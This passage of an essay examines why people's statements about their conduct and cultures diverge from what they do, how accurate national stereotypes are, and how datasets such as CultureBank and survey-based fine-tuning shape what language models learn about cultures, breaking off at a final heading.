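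Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" Of the 128 establishments that replied, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. He also received replies from 128 establishments the three had not visited, and 113 of those said no, so the visits probably had little effect on the answers.

Later critics found several flaws in LaPiere's study. The owner or manager may have answered the letter, whereas a desk clerk or waiter had received the couple. LaPiere was usually with them, though they were served 31 times in his absence. About half of the establishments never replied. The couple were charming and well dressed and spoke English without a foreign accent, so they probably differed from the people a hotel owner in 1932 pictured on reading "members of the Chinese race". The letter also asked what the owner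 would do, which psychologists now call a behavioral intention, rather than whether the owner liked Chinese guests.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that people have also commonly misread LaPiere's study. On their reading, LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, so the study showed a gap between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures, not between attitudes and behavior. This reading gives no more reason than the usual one to trust people's statements as a guide to their conduct.

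The flaws make it impossible to say how many owners contradicted themselves, but the letters were still a poor guide to what would happen to this couple at the front desk. An owner lost nothing by writing "no", while a clerk who refused two polite customers would have lost a sale and perhaps caused a scene. The replies may instead have been a fair guide to the policy that owners thought a respectable business should profess.

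In LaPiere's study, people behaved better than they said they would. The sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian found the reverse in an experiment that Jerolmack and Khan (2014) recount in *Talk Is Cheap*. They asked employers whether they would hire a hypothetical black applicant with a criminal record, and also observed how employers responded when such men applied. The survey answers implied that 61.7 per cent of employers would respond favorably, but only 14.7 per cent called the applicant back.

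A researcher who knows only that people misreport their conduct cannot tell which way to correct the reports. Hotel owners overstated their readiness to discriminate and employers understated it, just as men and women in Norwich misreported their vowels in opposite directions. In each case, people probably said what they thought was right or attractive to say, which varies with the group and the decade.

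### The dispute over interviews

The sociologists Jerolmack and Khan use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it, and they accuse many of their colleagues of committing it. They reject the inference mainly because conduct depends heavily on the setting and on who else is present, and an interview is just one more setting. They take an example from a 1958 article by Dean and Whyte, in which a young housewife tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then goes shopping with a friend she feels competitive with and buys a dress she can't afford. Dean and Whyte see no point in asking whether the statement or the purchase reveals her real attitude, since both are responses to the company she is in.

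In the 1950s, the sociologist Warriner found that people in a small Kansas community publicly condemned alcohol and voted to keep the town dry, though many of them drank moderately at home. He thought their public statements were sincere in their way, because they wanted to uphold the community's standards in public. Someone who asked residents about local customs would have learned those standards, but would have had to be invited into their homes to learn that many of them drank.

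Misreporting also varies between countries, which is a serious problem for anyone comparing cultures. Jerolmack and Khan cite research by Brenner finding that Americans report going to church about twice as often as they do, while Europeans show no such bias. A researcher who took both at their word would exaggerate the difference in churchgoing and miss that Americans are apparently keener to be seen as churchgoers.

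Dean suggested that factory workers who exaggerated how often they went to union meetings were answering a different question, such as how often it would be appropriate to go. The GLOBE project, a large international survey of managers, asks them both how people in their society behave ("practices"), for instance how much they plan for the future, and how people there should behave ("values"). Asking both questions makes it harder to confuse an ideal with a description. But the practices scores are still managers' opinions of their compatriots, so they could reflect a popular image of a society as well as how people there behave.

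Researchers who rely on interviews have replied that Jerolmack and Khan undervalue talk. *Interviews and Inference* (Tavory, 2020) summarizes one response, in which Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler argue that talk is itself a kind of action and that the stories people tell are essential to understanding how they see themselves and the social world. Lamont's 1992 book on how French and American men judge other people gives an example. Much of looking down on someone takes place in talk, so an interviewer who hears it is observing the conduct in question. *Reassessing the Problem Response to Jerolmack and Khan* (Cerulo, 2014) draws on research into culture and thought to argue for a more moderate version of the critique.

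Another sociologist, Stephen Vaisey, agreed that interviews are a poor guide to action but defended surveys with fixed answers. He reasoned that people tick a box quickly and by intuition, much as they make everyday decisions. In one study, what American teenagers said in 2002 about how they would decide between right and wrong predicted the behavior they reported in 2005. Jerolmack and Khan object that Vaisey observed no behavior other than answering surveys. Two rounds of the same survey may agree because the survey situation is the same each time.

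The two sides are closer than the title *Talk Is Cheap* suggests. Jerolmack and Khan accept that speech is a form of behavior, and that interviews are useful for learning what people want, fear and think right. They ask only that researchers show that a type of account predicts other behavior before using it to make claims about that behavior. This seems reasonable, and it matters more for a dataset of cultural facts than for most interview studies, because an interviewer can ask a follow-up question and usually knows who is speaking. A program that turns a forum post into a record of what people in Kansas do has neither advantage. Lamont and Swidler's reply still applies to the forum, where posting is itself conduct.

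### Why the wording of the question matters

By the late 1960s, attitudes in general seemed to predict behavior poorly. In a 1969 review, the psychologist Allan Wicker found that the average correlation between people's attitudes and their behavior was only about .15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein later argued that the questions researchers asked didn't match the behavior they measured. An act has a target, a context and a time, and a question that leaves these out can't be expected to predict it.

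Davidson and Jaccard tested this in 1979 with married women and the contraceptive pill, in a study that the Frankfurt slides also describe. Women's attitude to birth control in general had almost no correlation (.08) with whether they used the pill over the next two years. The correlation was .32 for their attitude to the pill itself, .53 for their attitude to using it, and .57 when the question also mentioned the next two years. Answers to the most general question accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in behavior, and answers to the most specific one for about a third.

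LaPiere's letter was a vague question in this sense. If he had described the couple and given the date, some owners might have written back to offer a room. Many cultural statements are vaguer than his letter. "Japanese people value politeness" specifies no act, setting or time, so it is hard to say what a waiter in Osaka would have to do to contradict it. A visitor could check "Diners in Tokyo restaurants leave no tip" by eating at one, because the statement specifies an act and a setting.

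However, a precise question does not ensure that people's answers match their conduct. Pager and Quillian described a particular kind of applicant to the employers, and Tran's questionnaire specified the car and the compliment, yet the answers in both studies were far from what people did. Both studies asked people to imagine a face-to-face meeting, whereas Davidson and Jaccard asked women about something they did regularly and largely in private.

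Correlations can also hide an error that everybody makes. If every American claimed to attend church exactly twice as often as they did, the claims would correlate perfectly with attendance but put the national rate at double its true level. Davidson and Jaccard's result shows that specific questions are better at telling one person from another, but not that people's answers are right on average, which is what a statement about a whole society needs.

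### Which reports to trust

These studies suggest which reports deserve more confidence, but we can't derive an average error rate from them, because researchers tended to look where they suspected a gap between reports and conduct. Most of the studies also don't concern the kind of customs described in guidebooks.

People are likely to report an act accurately if it has a name and a definite occasion, and if neither answer would embarrass them. Whether someone left a tip last night probably qualifies, at least in a country where nobody would think less of them either way. It also helps if the question resembles the act. Attitudes predict voting unusually well, with correlations as high as .85 according to a review that Jerolmack and Khan cite, and a voter chooses alone from a list of options, much like a person filling in a survey.

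People are poor at reporting conduct that varies by degrees, such as how they pronounce a vowel, and probably at reporting how long they pause. Their reports are also poor when one answer earns more respect than the other, and which answer that is varies from place to place. They are also poor at reporting what they do in response to someone else, such as ignoring a remark, adding a "ne?" or deciding at the front desk to welcome particular guests. Much of cultural competence consists of such responses.

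People can often state a rule correctly even when they don't follow it. Tran's students knew that English speakers say "thank you" for a compliment, and the Kansas townspeople knew that the town disapproved of drinking. Such a statement becomes inaccurate when someone records it as a description of what people do. The claim that Vietnamese students in Australia thank people for compliments would have been wrong about nearly four in five of the everyday responses in Tran's notes, even though the students themselves had supplied the evidence for it.

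## When generalisations about a group are accurate, useful or harmful

A friend who warns someone moving to Hamburg that Germans are punctual is repeating a stereotype in both senses of the word, but the newcomer may well find the warning useful. If most stereotypes were this useful, it would hardly matter that data mined from comments are full of them. Psychologists have tested how accurate such beliefs are, and the results differ sharply between kinds of groups.

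### What "Germans are punctual" claims

"Germans are punctual" is a generic statement, a generalisation with no stated quantity. One late German would refute "all Germans are punctual", and a survey could refute "most Germans are punctual", but it is unclear what would refute the generic. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though drakes and ducklings don't. People also accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", although very few mosquitoes do. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that people need only a few cases to accept a generic about something dangerous.

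People also accept generics that are true of only some members of a group, yet assume that a generic they hear is true of nearly all of them. The psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman invented some animals and told participants what share of them had a feature, such as purple feathers. Participants often accepted the generic even when only a minority of the animals had the feature. Other participants, who heard only the generic, guessed that nearly all the animals had it. If the same happens with nationalities, a traveller who has met a few prompt Germans may say that Germans are prompt, and a listener may then expect almost every German to be prompt.

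Mining such remarks for data can add to the problem. Zhou and colleagues describe a template in which people in a group "widely" accept a belief. A program that fits a forum post about punctual Germans to this template adds a claim about quantity that was not in the post.

Generics may also encourage essentialism, the belief that members of a group share an inborn nature that makes them behave as they do. The psychologist Marjorie Rhodes and her colleagues read four-year-olds and adults a picture book about "Zarpies", an invented group whose members varied in sex, age and skin color. Some participants heard generics about what Zarpies do, while others heard the same facts about one Zarpie at a time. Those who heard generics were more likely to hold essentialist beliefs about Zarpies. When the researchers led parents to hold such beliefs, the parents used more generics in talking to their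 children about Zarpies. Participants knew nothing else about Zarpies, though, so one more generic about Germans probably has much less effect on an adult who has worked with several Germans.

### National character and measured personality

In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (2005), Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. They compared the answers with personality questionnaires in which people had described themselves or someone they knew on the same 30 traits. Psychologists group these traits into five factors. The one closest to punctuality is conscientiousness, which includes being orderly, dutiful and self-disciplined.

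Any two people from the same culture agreed only slightly about its typical member, with a median correlation of .17. But the average rating from about 81 raters per culture was very stable, so each culture had a shared image of itself. That image was almost unrelated to the questionnaire results, with a median correlation of .04 across the traits.

Beliefs about a country's typical person can differ widely from ratings of actual people, as they do in Germany and Chile. German raters put the typical German at 59.5 for conscientiousness, and Chileans put the typical Chilean at 38.4, on a scale where the international average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. When people rated individuals they knew, the averages were 52.3 in Germany and 52.2 in Chile.

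The images also made cultures look more different than the questionnaires did. Raters put the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian on conscientiousness, but in ratings of individuals no two cultures differed by more than 8 points. These figures are hard to compare because they come from different questionnaires. Anu Realo and her colleagues avoided this problem in six countries of northern and eastern Europe by using the same questions for national images and for people's descriptions of their own personalities. The countries' images of themselves differed six times as much as the personality descriptions did.

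In *Personality traits across countries*, Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017) used an online survey of 130,602 people in 22 countries and also found that the countries differ little in personality. The survey was in English, so respondents from different countries may have been more alike than their wider populations are.

### Local standards of comparison

Critics object that the questionnaires may be at fault. People asked whether they are orderly have to compare themselves with somebody, probably those around them. Zou, Tam and Morris (2009), in *Culture as Common Sense*, illustrate the problem with body weight. If Americans rate their weight against the typical American and Japanese people rate theirs against the typical Japanese person, the two averages will be the same, even though Americans are heavier. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect. Perhaps Germans score only a little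 above average on conscientiousness because they compare themselves with other Germans.

Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, therefore looked for signs of conscientiousness that don't depend on how people rate themselves. Their measures included how fast postal workers served customers, how accurate the clocks in public banks were, national wealth and life expectancy. These correlated strongly with beliefs about national character, but not with people's ratings of themselves or their peers. On this evidence, the stereotypes reflected national differences in conscientiousness more accurately than the questionnaires did.

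How people answer questionnaires could also distort the scores. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) gives the example of Japan, which scores no higher than the United States on conscientiousness despite its reputation. Japanese respondents are less likely than Americans to choose the ends of a scale, and Asian respondents are less likely to overstate their good qualities. Both habits may lower Japan's average.

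In *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013) replied to critics. They argued that if people compared themselves only with their compatriots, every country would score about the same, but countries differ in both self-reports and ratings by others. A weaker reference-group effect would shrink these differences but should leave the countries in roughly the same order. They also cited a study in which people in 21 cultures rated the conscientiousness of the same fictional characters. Standards hardly varied between cultures, which is direct evidence against a reference-group effect for conscientiousness, the trait in dispute. They acknowledged that nobody had run such a test for the other four personality factors.

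Postal speed and the accuracy of bank clocks are doubtful measures of a country's conscientiousness too. Mõttus, Allik and Realo (2010), in *An Attempt to Validate National Mean Scores of Conscientiousness*, point out that the very few people who look after a country's bank clocks may not resemble the rest of its population. A pattern found among individuals can also reverse when countries are compared. For example, unhappy people are more likely to kill themselves, but suicide rates are higher in countries where people are happier on average.

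National wealth is a particularly awkward measure of a stereotype's accuracy because people know which countries are rich. McCrae and colleagues suggest that raters assume the citizens of a wealthy country are hardworking, so the stereotype would match the country's wealth whether or not it was true. Among the 50 American states, where people presumably share a standard of comparison, richer states scored slightly lower on conscientiousness (a correlation of -.19).

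The critics have shown that the questionnaires are too uncertain to prove a stereotype false. For example, correcting national conscientiousness scores for extreme answers noticeably changed the order of countries (the old and new orders correlated at .68). But some reasons to doubt the stereotypes don't depend on the exact scores. People from warmer climates are reputed to have warmer personalities (a correlation of .54), which looks more like a metaphor than an observation. According to the stereotypes, Canadians also resemble Indians and the people of Burkina Faso far more than they resemble Americans.

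The review *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* reports that Canadians and Americans have nearly opposite images of themselves, but that when people in each country described a compatriot they knew well, the average personality profiles were the same. If the two populations do share a profile, at least one of the images must be wrong.

### Groups that people judge well

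Generalisations about nationality seem to be especially inaccurate. McCrae and colleagues asked 3,323 people in 26 countries to rate typical boys, girls, men and women of various ages. Beliefs about how age groups differ correlated .74 with measured personality, beliefs about the sexes .67, and beliefs about nations .12. Raters used the same 30 scales each time, so the scales can't explain why they did so much worse on nations.

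Lee Jussim, who co-wrote the study, is among the psychologists who argue that their field has been too quick to call stereotypes false. Researchers had identified many ways people could go wrong, such as exaggerating real differences or forgetting people who don't fit the stereotype. But as the psychologist Janet Swim put it, "reasons for inaccuracy are not evidence of inaccuracy". Reviews of the evidence have found considerable accuracy in many widely shared beliefs about age, sex and race.

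Those who distrust stereotypes can accept these correlations and still object to how people use them. In this research, a stereotype is accurate if the average belief about a group matches the group's average. A stereotype can be accurate in this sense without explaining why the group is as it is, and even when the averages of different groups are very close. Measured differences in personality between the sexes, for instance, are small, even though people are broadly right about their direction. In ratings of individuals' conscientiousness, the two cultures furthest apart differed by 8 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring culture would outscore a random person from the other only about 70 per cent of the time. A recruiter who chose between them by nationality would be wrong in about three cases out of ten, and far more often for most pairs of countries.

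People probably judge the typical personalities of age and sex groups more accurately than those of nationalities because they meet men and women, and young and old people, every day and can compare them. A student in Santiago has few chances to compare Chileans with Germans. Shared beliefs about personality have been least accurate for nationalities, which matters for mined cultural data because they consist largely of statements about nations. Beliefs about national customs may be more accurate, since McCrae and colleagues limit their conclusion to personality traits, and a custom such as tipping is easier to observe.

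### What national stereotypes may reflect

Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman (2018), in *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, looked at what people write to find a source for stable national stereotypes that don't match people's personalities. Using 40 million tweets, they found the 120 words most typical of Canadians compared with Americans, and the 120 most typical of Americans compared with Canadians. The Canadian list included "great", "thanks", "hockey" and "amazing", while the American one included "hate", "bored", "damn" and a lot of stronger swearing. They showed each list to about 200 people, without naming a country, and asked them what the writer was like.

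Readers thought the Canadian writer was more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the other writer. The differences they saw between the two correlated strongly with the differences between the national stereotypes (.85), but hardly at all with the differences in personality questionnaires (-.04). The stereotype of Canadians may therefore reflect how they write in public, even if it doesn't match what they are like in private.

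The raters may also have guessed the country and then applied the stereotype. Of the 73 people who suggested a nationality for the American writer, 67 got it right. That explanation is less convincing for the Canadian list, which raters attributed to Americans almost as often as to Canadians. Snefjella and colleagues also worried that raters were reacting to words associated with Black Americans. They repeated the study without the most obvious of these words and again found a close resemblance to the stereotypes.

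If they are right, a stereotype can be wrong about what people are like and still reflect something those people do. It also becomes hard to tell what a language model has learned when it describes a country plausibly. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) points out that the model could be drawing on people's attitudes or on what others say about them.

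### Beliefs that guide conduct

Shared beliefs can matter even when they are false, because people act on them. A perceived norm is what people think others in their society do or approve of, whether or not they are right. The best defence of mined data is that if people's behaviour depends on what they believe their neighbours think, a record of those beliefs is useful for predicting it.

Zou and colleagues tested the idea with answers from 505 students in Arizona and Silesia. The students had rated various kinds of behavior, such as consulting one's family before an important decision, on how common they were in their country and how good or bad the students thought they were. Poles saw their compatriots as more group-minded than Americans saw theirs, but the two samples' own values did not differ significantly.

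The students also imagined that a soft-drink company had asked them to take part in a survey, and said how likely they were to agree if all of their fellow students had agreed and if none had. Those who thought their society was group-minded gave more weight to what the others had done, with correlations of .24 in the United States and .32 in Poland. The correlations with students' own values were only .08 and .10.

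A second study showed students in the United States and Hong Kong a picture of one fish swimming in front of several others. The American students were more likely to explain that fish's movement by something inside the fish. The two groups were equally inclined to explain behavior by character, but the Americans thought their compatriots were more inclined to do so than the Hong Kong students thought theirs were. These perceptions accounted for a modest part of the difference in how the two groups explained the fish's movement.

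In the last experiment, 121 students in Hong Kong who knew both Chinese and American culture well answered the same questions about the fish. Half received a letter from a researcher with a Chinese name at a local university, and half from one with an English name at Boston University. Students who got the first letter made judgments that followed what they thought Chinese people believed, while those who got the second followed what they thought Americans believed. The same person could draw on either set of beliefs, depending on who was asking.

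These results fit the anthropologist Roger Keesing's earlier description of a person's cultural competence as "his theory of what his fellows know, believe, and mean". Zou and colleagues cite research showing that immigrants adjust better if they have an accurate idea of what people in their new country generally believe. Comments that record those beliefs could therefore help a newcomer.

However, the research supports using a narrower kind of data than teams usually mine. The students reported what they thought people in their own society believed. Americans discussing Japan on a forum reveal a perceived norm only if they are describing what Americans think, and there is little reason to expect their beliefs about Japan to guide people in Japan. A dataset would have to separate insiders' beliefs from outsiders' before anyone could use it this way.

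The predictions also relied on differences between individuals. Within each country, some students thought their society more group-minded than others did, and responded accordingly. A record stating that Poles are group-minded leaves out this variation. Zou and colleagues also measured how students rated imagined situations, not what they did in real ones, and the gap between written and spoken replies to compliments suggests that the two may differ. Perceived norms do not always predict better than personal views. Zou and colleagues conclude that, across the four studies, perceived norms explained cultural differences about as well as personal views did.

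Perceived norms also often overstate support for traditional views, because people mention those views to one another as common ground and each assumes the other holds them. In the 1960s, white Americans overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation, and those with only white friends and acquaintances overestimated it most. A dataset built from their remarks might have predicted how cautiously some of them would speak in public. But anyone who treated it as a record of private opinion would have repeated the error, and a system that passed that error on to users could have helped keep segregation respectable.

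### Teaching people by description

Learning descriptions of other cultures may not teach people to see them accurately. Terracciano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts in cross-cultural psychology did no better than chance at matching 26 cultures to their measured personalities. Personal experience did not clearly help either. Judges who had lived in both the United States and the Philippines largely agreed on how Americans and Filipinos differ, but their answers did not match the questionnaires. The doubts about the questionnaires apply to both studies, so the studies are only weak evidence that the experts were wrong. They do suggest that agreement among knowledgeable people isn't enough to show that they are right.

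In business schools, teachers often replace popular images of a nation with research scores, such as how individualistic a country is or how much its people dislike uncertainty. The management scholars Joyce Osland and Allan Bird call the result "sophisticated stereotyping", because students then apply the score to everyone from that country. In their example, Japanese firms have tended to write short contracts with deliberately vague clauses, while American firms try to cover every contingency. A student relying on the scores would expect the Japanese contracts to be more detailed, because Japan scores high on avoiding uncertainty and the United States low.

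Osland and Bird want teachers to keep such scores as a first guess. They also want students to learn which value takes priority in a given situation, and that requires examples of people dealing with one another. Some of the first guesses are poorly supported. Zou and colleagues cite reviews of many studies that found no reliable difference in how strongly Japanese and American people personally hold collectivist values, though textbooks commonly present the two countries as opposites.

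An accurate description can also mislead people who guess at the reason behind it. McCrae and colleagues recount how the anthropologist April Leininger gave personality questionnaires to Vietnamese Americans, a group with a well-founded reputation for doing well at school. She was surprised when they scored slightly below average on conscientiousness. After several months among them, she decided that the scores were right and that her informants worked hard because their families and friends pressed them to get ahead, not because they were unusually driven. A teacher who knew only the reputation might praise such a student's self-discipline and fail to notice the pressure.

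In medicine, a wrong guess about a patient based on their ethnic group can affect their care. Health services have promoted cultural competence to reduce inequalities in treatment, but the training has often consisted of lists of what patients from a given ethnic group believe. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman and the anthropologist Peter Benson criticise these lists for treating culture as a fixed set of traits that explains how a patient behaves. They describe a Mexican immigrant in the United States whose young son had HIV and kept missing appointments. The father understood HIV and its treatment well, but he was a poorly paid bus driver who often worked late at night and could not bring the boy in as often as the doctors wanted. The clinicians had suspected that his culture gave him a different understanding of the disease.

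A single case can't show how often this happens, and Kleinman and Benson chose this one to make a point. But it does show that a more accurate list would not have solved the problem. Even if many Mexican immigrants did understand HIV differently, this father did not, and the list would have given his doctors a reason to stop looking for another explanation. Kleinman and Benson recommend that doctors ask patients and their families what matters most to them in the illness and in their lives. If his doctors had asked the father, they would probably have heard about his shifts.

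## What models learn when trained on descriptions of cultures

Doctors who have a list of what Mexican patients believe can still put it aside and ask the patient. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on such a list changes the model's answers to every user, and the people the list describes get no chance to correct it. How much this matters depends on how the list was made and what the model learns from it.

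### One comment's path into a dataset

CultureBank is a collection of about 23,000 statements about cultures, roughly half from TikTok and half from Reddit. Shi, Li and colleagues (*CultureBank*, 2024) built the TikTok half from 34,000 posts tagged "#culturaldifference" or "#cultureshock" and 720,000 English comments from 2019 to 2023. Zhou and colleagues cite CultureBank as an example of mining culture from comments.

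Suppose someone posted one of the team's example sentences, "In Japan, people do not give tips", under a video about culture shock. A small classifier that the team had trained on 280 labeled examples would first judge whether the comment was about culture. The classifier kept about 400,000 of the 720,000 comments, and it classified 79 of 100 test comments correctly.

Llama 2, a language model from Meta, then copied the content into a form with fields for the cultural group, the setting, the people involved and what they do. A record could therefore hold much more of the situation than a statement that a group accepts a belief. But the form had no field for the commenter. A waiter in Osaka and a tourist from Ohio who both wrote that people in Japan do not tip would have produced the same entry, and nobody could later separate insiders' beliefs from outsiders'. Shi and colleagues recommend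 that future datasets record whose perspective a description reflects.

The instructions also told Llama 2 to leave out "widespread practices that are not distinctly tied to a specific cultural identity". This rule would probably have excluded a comment that diners in Japan thank the waiter, because diners in many countries do the same.

Programs that group similar sentences may separate "Japanese people tip" from "Japanese people do not tip", although both concern the same custom. To keep such pairs together, Shi and colleagues added an optional step that makes negative statements positive and reverses their agreement scores. "Japanese people do not tip", with a score of 1, would become "Japanese people give tips", with a score of 0.

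The team grouped similar entries, discarded any group with fewer than five, and had another model, Mixtral, write one summary for each remaining group. They told Mixtral to include only the "dominating opinion" when comments conflicted. Each record also included the average of the group's agreement scores. This improves on a flat assertion by giving some idea of how much opinions vary, but it measures agreement among commenters, some of whom may never have been to Japan. Finally, filters and human reviewers removed offensive material and personal information, leaving 11,754 records from TikTok.

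Shi and colleagues print the record on tipping in Japan as a paragraph of prose. Its first sentence says that in Japanese restaurants "it is customary for customers to attempt to tip service staff". It then says that tipping is rude or unnecessary in Japan, and ends by calling the practice "highly controversial among the sampled population". The odd beginning probably comes from the reversed sentence. The ending probably comes from Shi and colleagues' instructions to the model that wrote such paragraphs. The instructions suggested describing records with low agreement scores as "highly controversial". If nearly every commenter had written that nobody tips in Japan, the score would have been close to 0, and the paragraph would have presented their consensus as a controversy.

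Four annotators checked a random sample of 200 records. They found 93.3 per cent of the TikTok records "traceable", meaning they could find related information online. Shi and colleagues checked traceability rather than factual accuracy because self-reports are hard to verify. The check is a reasonable way to catch statements that a language model has made up, but it would also pass false beliefs that are easy to find online, such as the claim that only Pittsburghers say "yinz".

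Later users may not notice the difference. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a Locai Labs model used CultureBank records to generate training answers suited to British users. The report calls CultureBank "validated by members of the respective cultural groups", which is a much stronger check than looking for traces of 200 records online.

### Why striking customs crowd out ordinary ones

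Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people often post only when a custom surprises or shocks them. This leads to what researchers call reporting bias, a potentially large mismatch between how often things happen and how often people mention them.

Suppose visitors to Japan have 1,000 encounters with local habits and find 20 of them striking. They comment on 10 of the striking ones and on one of the other 980. About 91 per cent of their comments then concern the 2 per cent of encounters they found striking.

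These comments could all be true and still overrepresent striking habits. Collecting more of them would not correct this. With ten times as many encounters, there would be 100 comments on striking habits and about 10 on the rest, so striking habits would still account for 91 per cent. CultureBank's minimum of five comments could even raise that share. If the 10 comments on ordinary habits were each about a different habit, none of those habits would reach the minimum, and the dataset would contain only striking ones.

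People post about striking encounters more often than ordinary ones, but the rates are unknown, so researchers can't correct for the difference. People who have an uneventful dinner in Tokyo leave no record of not posting about it. If researchers knew that people posted about one in 2 striking encounters and one in 1,000 ordinary ones, they could count each comment on a striking encounter as 2 encounters and each comment on an ordinary one as 1,000. CultureBank's method also favors striking encounters, because the team searched for posts about culture shock and then told Llama 2 to skip what cultures have in common.

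The bias toward recording what surprises visitors hardly matters for some purposes. Travellers want to know what will be different, so a chatbot can usefully warn them about tips and omit the fact that diners pay before they leave. The bias does more harm when a developer uses the same records to train a model to write a story set in Osaka or answer as a Japanese customer would, because the records contain many examples of what startles visitors and few of how people there spend most of the day.

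### What fine-tuning on CultureBank changed

Shi and colleagues first trained models on 9,402 of the TikTok records, then on 2,000 questions the models had answered poorly, paired with answers written with access to the relevant record. To test the models, they had a language model invent a client with a related problem for each of 1,169 records held back from training. For the record on tipping, the client was an American planning a first trip to Japan who always tips generously at home and does not want to offend anyone. OpenAI's GPT-4 then judged whether each of the trained models' answers conveyed the original record.

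Mixtral's score rose from 66.9 to 68.7 out of 100, and a small version of Llama 2 went from 62.5 to 64.7. In 50 comparisons, human judges rated the fine-tuned Mixtral's answer more culturally aware than the original's 36 per cent of the time, tied 49 per cent of the time, and less aware about 15 per cent of the time. The judges said the choice was difficult, partly because they didn't belong to the cultures in question.

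These gains are small, and the automatic score depends on CultureBank's own records. If a record contains a popular mistake, a model that repeats the mistake will score higher than one that corrects it. The score therefore can't show whether a model has become more accurate about Japan or merely better at reproducing what commenters tend to write about it.

More specific answers can also look better informed than they are. Shi and colleagues give the example of a health-conscious backpacker who wants to enjoy European dairy products safely. GPT-4 produced ten general tips, such as drinking plenty of water. The fine-tuned model recommended French cheese shops and Parmigiano Reggiano, which is more helpful to someone interested in local food, but it also recommended Prosciutto di Parma, which is ham, not dairy. Fine-tuning can also make a model overreact to sensitive words, as happened in *The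 "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) when a model was fine-tuned only on questions that concealed a taboo.

Two tests did not depend on CultureBank's records. GlobalOpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of people in different countries. CultureNLI compares a model's judgments of whether one statement follows from another with those of American or Indian annotators. The table shows Mixtral's results before fine-tuning and after each of two methods, one that trained it to imitate good answers and one that trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones.

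| Test | Before | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureBank's own questions | 66.9 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 79.5 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| CultureNLI, American labels | 59.9 | 61.5 | 56.3 |
| CultureNLI, Indian labels | 60.8 | 61.3 | 55.4 |

The version that did best on CultureBank's own questions did worse on CultureNLI than the model Shi and colleagues started with. The imitation version improved slightly on every test, so the records seem to have some use beyond CultureBank itself. Developers now use much stronger models, but one trained on the same records would still learn from the same selection of comments.

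### Training on surveys

Surveys avoid much of this selection because organisers put the same questions to a broad sample of people, including those who find nothing remarkable about their own habits, and respondents speak for themselves. The World Values Survey, which records people's views in many countries on matters such as the importance of family, has therefore become a common source of training data. If models trained on it still form a crude picture of each country, comments can't be the only cause.

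In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on the survey for ten cultures, each defined by language and country. For each culture they made an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how the model behaves. They tested every adapter on texts from all ten cultures that human annotators had labeled as offensive or not. If the Korean adapter had captured something particular to Korea, it should have handled the Korean texts better than the Turkish or German adapter did. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such pattern when trained only on the survey.

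To measure the effect, Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each adapter's score on its own culture's texts by the best score that any adapter achieved on them. If the Korean adapter scored 30 on the Korean texts and the best adapter, the Turkish one, scored 40, Korea's ratio would be 0.75. The average ratio over the ten cultures is the model's distinctiveness, which reaches 1 when no adapter outscores a culture's own adapter on that culture's texts.

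They also tried adding Wikipedia articles about each culture and situational norms from NormAd, a collection of everyday scenes that other researchers use as a test. A scene might be about how to treat older people at a formal gathering. The table gives the distinctiveness for each combination.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
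| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and situational norms | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adding situational norms to the survey helped all three models, but only Llama gained much. Combining all three sources did no better than the survey alone for Llama and worse for the other two, although Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that richer descriptions keep cultures distinct. The added norms also raised Llama's score for recognising offensive texts from about 30 to 41 out of 100, while the other models' scores hardly changed. Some of the improvement from training may have been unrelated to culture, since even training on the survey alone cut the share of Llama's responses that were nonsensical or ignored the instructions, from 21 to 11 per cent.

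Distinctiveness would also be a perfect 1 if all ten adapters behaved identically, because each would tie for the best score on its own culture's texts. Qwen's high scores could therefore mean that its adapters preserved the differences between cultures or that they barely differed from one another. Llama's low score with the survey alone is easier to interpret. It means that adapters for other cultures often did considerably better on a culture's texts than that culture's own adapter.

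Even a perfect measure of distinctiveness would not measure accuracy, because a caricature is distinctive too. A model trained on popular ideas about national character would distinguish the Swiss from the Indonesians very clearly, whether or not they differ that much. An adapter can also get many of its own culture's texts wrong and still rank first on them, as long as the other nine do worse.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, separate these possibilities with three imaginary models. One gives every group the same answers, one exaggerates the differences between groups, and one produces differences of the right size but assigns them to the wrong groups. All three match the population's overall answers exactly and are almost equally accurate about each group on average, so those two measures would not reveal what is wrong with any of them.

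They also fine-tuned six models toward Germany and Mexico with CultureLLM, the method Adilazuarda and colleagues had built on. CultureLLM trains a model on a country's average survey answers and paraphrases of the questions. They scored the results from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines accuracy with the size and placement of group differences. On average, the score fell slightly, by 0.024 for the German versions and 0.014 for the Mexican ones. The Mexican training brought the models closer to the average Mexican answer but did not improve how well they represented differences among Mexicans.

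### How one answer replaces many

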